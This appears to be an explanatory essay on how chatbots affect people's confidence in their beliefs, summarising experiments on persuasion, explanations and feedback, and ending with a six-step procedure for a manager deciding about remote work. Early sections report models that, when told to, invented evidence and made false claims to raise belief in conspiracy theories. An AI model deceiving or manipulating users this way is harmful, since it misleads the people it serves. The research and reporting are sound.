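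The chatbot was much less accurate when promoting a theory if it was allowed to lie. Without instructions to be accurate, 23% of the standard GPT-4o's claims in favour of theories were false, compared with 4.5% of its claims against them. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, the shares were 6% and 4%. But the chatbot did not need to lie to persuade people. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, a GPT-4o that was free to lie still raised belief by about 11 points. It could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them.

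The last of the four experiments gave newer models permission to invent evidence and told them to promote the participant's theory:

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

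GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. Of the three models that usually followed the instruction, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most. This counts against the idea that persuasion depends on falsehood, but it doesn't show that honesty persuades better, because the models differ in many other ways. Companies have since released newer versions of all four models, which may behave differently.

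Corrections worked well in the first experiment. Participants who had heard the case for a theory learned that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The belief of the participant who had discussed chemical trails fell from 99% to 10%. This kind of correction would help the manager less, because a fact-checker would find nothing false on her page.

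### Who chooses the side

The LLM that lowers a stranger's confidence in a conspiracy theory works in much the same way as the one that raises the manager's confidence about remote work. They differ in who chose the conclusion. The manager chose one she already held, while the researchers chose one their participants rejected, so the participants heard facts they would probably not have looked for.

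How much opposing evidence a chatbot presents probably matters too. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot brought people with opposing views closer together, while the version that gave fewer opposing arguments made people surer of their own side. The evidence on politics is weaker. The ordinary GPT-4o tested by Rathje and colleagues did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, but that doesn't show it made them more moderate.

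An AI sometimes presents opposing evidence without being asked. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue truthfully for a conspiracy theory, it failed to do so in 15% of conversations. In those conversations, it often began with accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. The manager can't count on this, because the evidence about remote work is less one-sided than the evidence about most conspiracy theories.

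Lower confidence is not always an improvement. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues took the correct answer each participant was most confident in, at 95% on average, and had an LLM argue for the wrong answer. Among people who had received no feedback on its earlier advice, the LLM persuaded 44% to abandon the correct answer. A page against the manager's view would have the same weakness as the page in its favour, so a drop in her confidence from 60% to 45% would be as hard to justify as her rise to 75%.

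Arguing back helps when a claim can be tested by reasoning. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days, so it reaches half its final size on day nine. LLMs instructed to defend day five conceded in 54% of conversations. Across all questions, LLMs conceded in 8% of conversations when defending a falsehood and in only one of 1,467 when defending the truth. But people have to challenge the LLM for this to help. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, whereas those who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were not. A chatbot is much less likely to be forced to concede a claim about remote work, which no short calculation can refute.

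### Arguments for and against an answer

If one-sided arguments make people overconfident, showing them both sides might correct this. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested the idea on 125 high-school graduates in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam. Few could have solved them alone. Participants also saw an AI's answers, half of which were wrong, and earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

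One group saw only the answers. The others also saw one of four texts: the reasoning trace (the working a model produces before it answers), a summary of that trace, an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall | Found the text helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
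| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% | 57% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% | 64% |
| Defence of the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% | 72% |

The defence of the answer made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, and they found it the most helpful text. Compared with the answer alone, arguments for and against it made people about seven points more likely to accept a right answer and seven points less likely to accept a wrong one.

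The differences are small, though. Each group had 25 people, and the two-sided text led to about 13 more correct judgements out of 200 than the answer alone, a difference chance could easily produce. Reasoning traces did as well overall as the two-sided text. Palod and colleagues also write that traces and defences raised false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, compared with no explanation. But in their own figures that share was highest with the answer alone, at 47%, compared with 44% with a defence, 42% with a trace and 41% with both sides.

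Participants also had no stake in the answers before they saw them. The manager might read the half of the page that agrees with her, skim the rest and feel she had been fair. Her interest in the opposing half matters because, in older research, listing reasons against one's own answer produced mixed results even when people came up with the reasons themselves.

### Explaining an answer back

Another approach makes the user do some of the explaining. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, gave 85 students and recent graduates two tasks, to learn an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. They assigned each person to one of four chatbots:

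- A standard chatbot gave full answers.
- A "future-self" chatbot gave an answer, asked the user to explain it in their own words and corrected any misunderstanding.
- A contrastive chatbot offered counterarguments and questions about common mistakes.
- A guided chatbot gave hints before it gave solutions.

Users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but their explanations scored only 1.90 out of 3 when graded by a researcher. People who had explained the answer back rated their understanding slightly lower, at 4.32, and scored higher, at 2.36, so their self-ratings were closer to their performance.

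This is encouraging but far from conclusive. People who had explained the answer back scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making several comparisons. Only guided hints on the coin puzzle clearly improved scores over the standard chatbot. The standard chatbot also gave longer answers than the others and lacked their summaries and quizzes, and either of these differences could explain part of the gap in scores. Despite its name, the future-self group explained the concept to the chatbot and got its feedback, so the experiment did not test the effect of explaining a subject alone.

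One practical difficulty is that people skip most opposing arguments when the arguments are optional. The contrastive chatbot offered people about 2.5 quizzes per task, and they answered about 0.8.

*Learning Through Dialogue* (Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka, 2026) examined 397 conversations with a chatbot about political issues such as crime and unemployment. People became more confident in their understanding when explanation made up more of the chatbot's replies, and only part of this was linked to signs that they were reflecting on what they read. Gains in knowledge depended entirely on such mental effort. The analysis is correlational, so people who were already gaining confidence may have asked for more explanation. Still, the results fit the idea that people can feel informed just from reading an explanation but have to think about it to learn from it.

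### Finding out whether the AI was right

People who learn how an AI's earlier advice turned out can adjust how much they trust it. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, an LLM that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 21% of participants who knew about its mistakes to accept another wrong answer, compared with 48% of those who did not know.

Feedback did harm when the LLM's earlier answers had been right. Among participants who had learned that its first four answers were correct, 67% accepted its fifth, which was wrong, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback. Knowing how often a source is right is a poor guide to whether it is right this time. The manager would also seldom get such feedback on a question like hers.

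Sources may be a partial substitute. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on an LLM's answers, both correct and incorrect, while sources made them rely less on the incorrect ones. Two other remedies have weaker support as solutions to the manager's problem. A chatbot that only disagrees may not lower confidence much. Wording that matches the AI's own uncertainty helps people judge its answers, but it doesn't help them judge a one-sided case they asked it to make.

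### A procedure for the manager

These findings suggest six steps the manager could take before the meeting. Researchers have tested some more thoroughly than others, and nobody has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | Status | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record a credence | Untested | Experimenters use such ratings to measure changes in belief, not to prevent them |
| 2. Ask without revealing one's view | Tested with AI | Chatbots' answers lean less towards the user; the effect on the user's confidence is unknown |
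| 3. Request the best case for each side | Tested with AI | Small groups who judged answers to exam problems, not their own opinions |
| 4. Check the decisive facts | Tested with AI | Corrections and feedback that researchers supplied; users did not do the checking |
| 5. Explain the matter unaided | Tested with AI for understanding, only without AI for opinions | People rate their own explanations lower after writing them; the effect on opinions has not replicated well |
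| 6. Record the credence again | Untested | As for the first step |

She starts by writing down 60% and her reasons for it. This will stop her from later mistaking the chatbot's reasons for ones she had all along. It could also make her reluctant to change the number. Jakesch and colleagues asked for people's prior opinions only after the writing task to avoid this risk.

Next she asks the chatbot what research shows about remote work and productivity, without mentioning her team or her opinion. Then she opens two new conversations and asks for the best case that remote work lowers productivity in one and the best case that it doesn't in the other. She words both requests the same way and asks for the same length. If both answers are good, neither should sway her much by itself, because the chatbot can easily write a good case for either side. She uses the two answers to list the facts on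 which the sides disagree.

She can't check all of these, so she picks the ones that would change her mind. In a study that didn't involve AI, Walters and colleagues found that people became less overconfident when they listed what they didn't know, and she could do the same. She doesn't know whether the firm that called its employees back became more productive afterwards, how many similar firms didn't call theirs back, or how often teams in her company's offices miss deadlines. She can look up the last of these herself, in records that a chatbot didn't select.

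Before she looks, she puts the pages away and writes out, step by step, how working from home would have delayed the two projects. She gets as far as new employees learning less, then notices that neither project had any. A client had kept changing the brief on one project, which she had never told the chatbot.

Suppose the records then show that office teams missed deadlines about as often as hers did. She judges this result to be two-thirds as likely if remote work lowers productivity as if it doesn't. Her odds that it does were 1.5 to 1, and multiplying them by two-thirds makes them even, so she writes down 50% and notes the records as her reason. If a colleague points out at the meeting that the office teams had harder projects, she will know which part of her estimate to revise.
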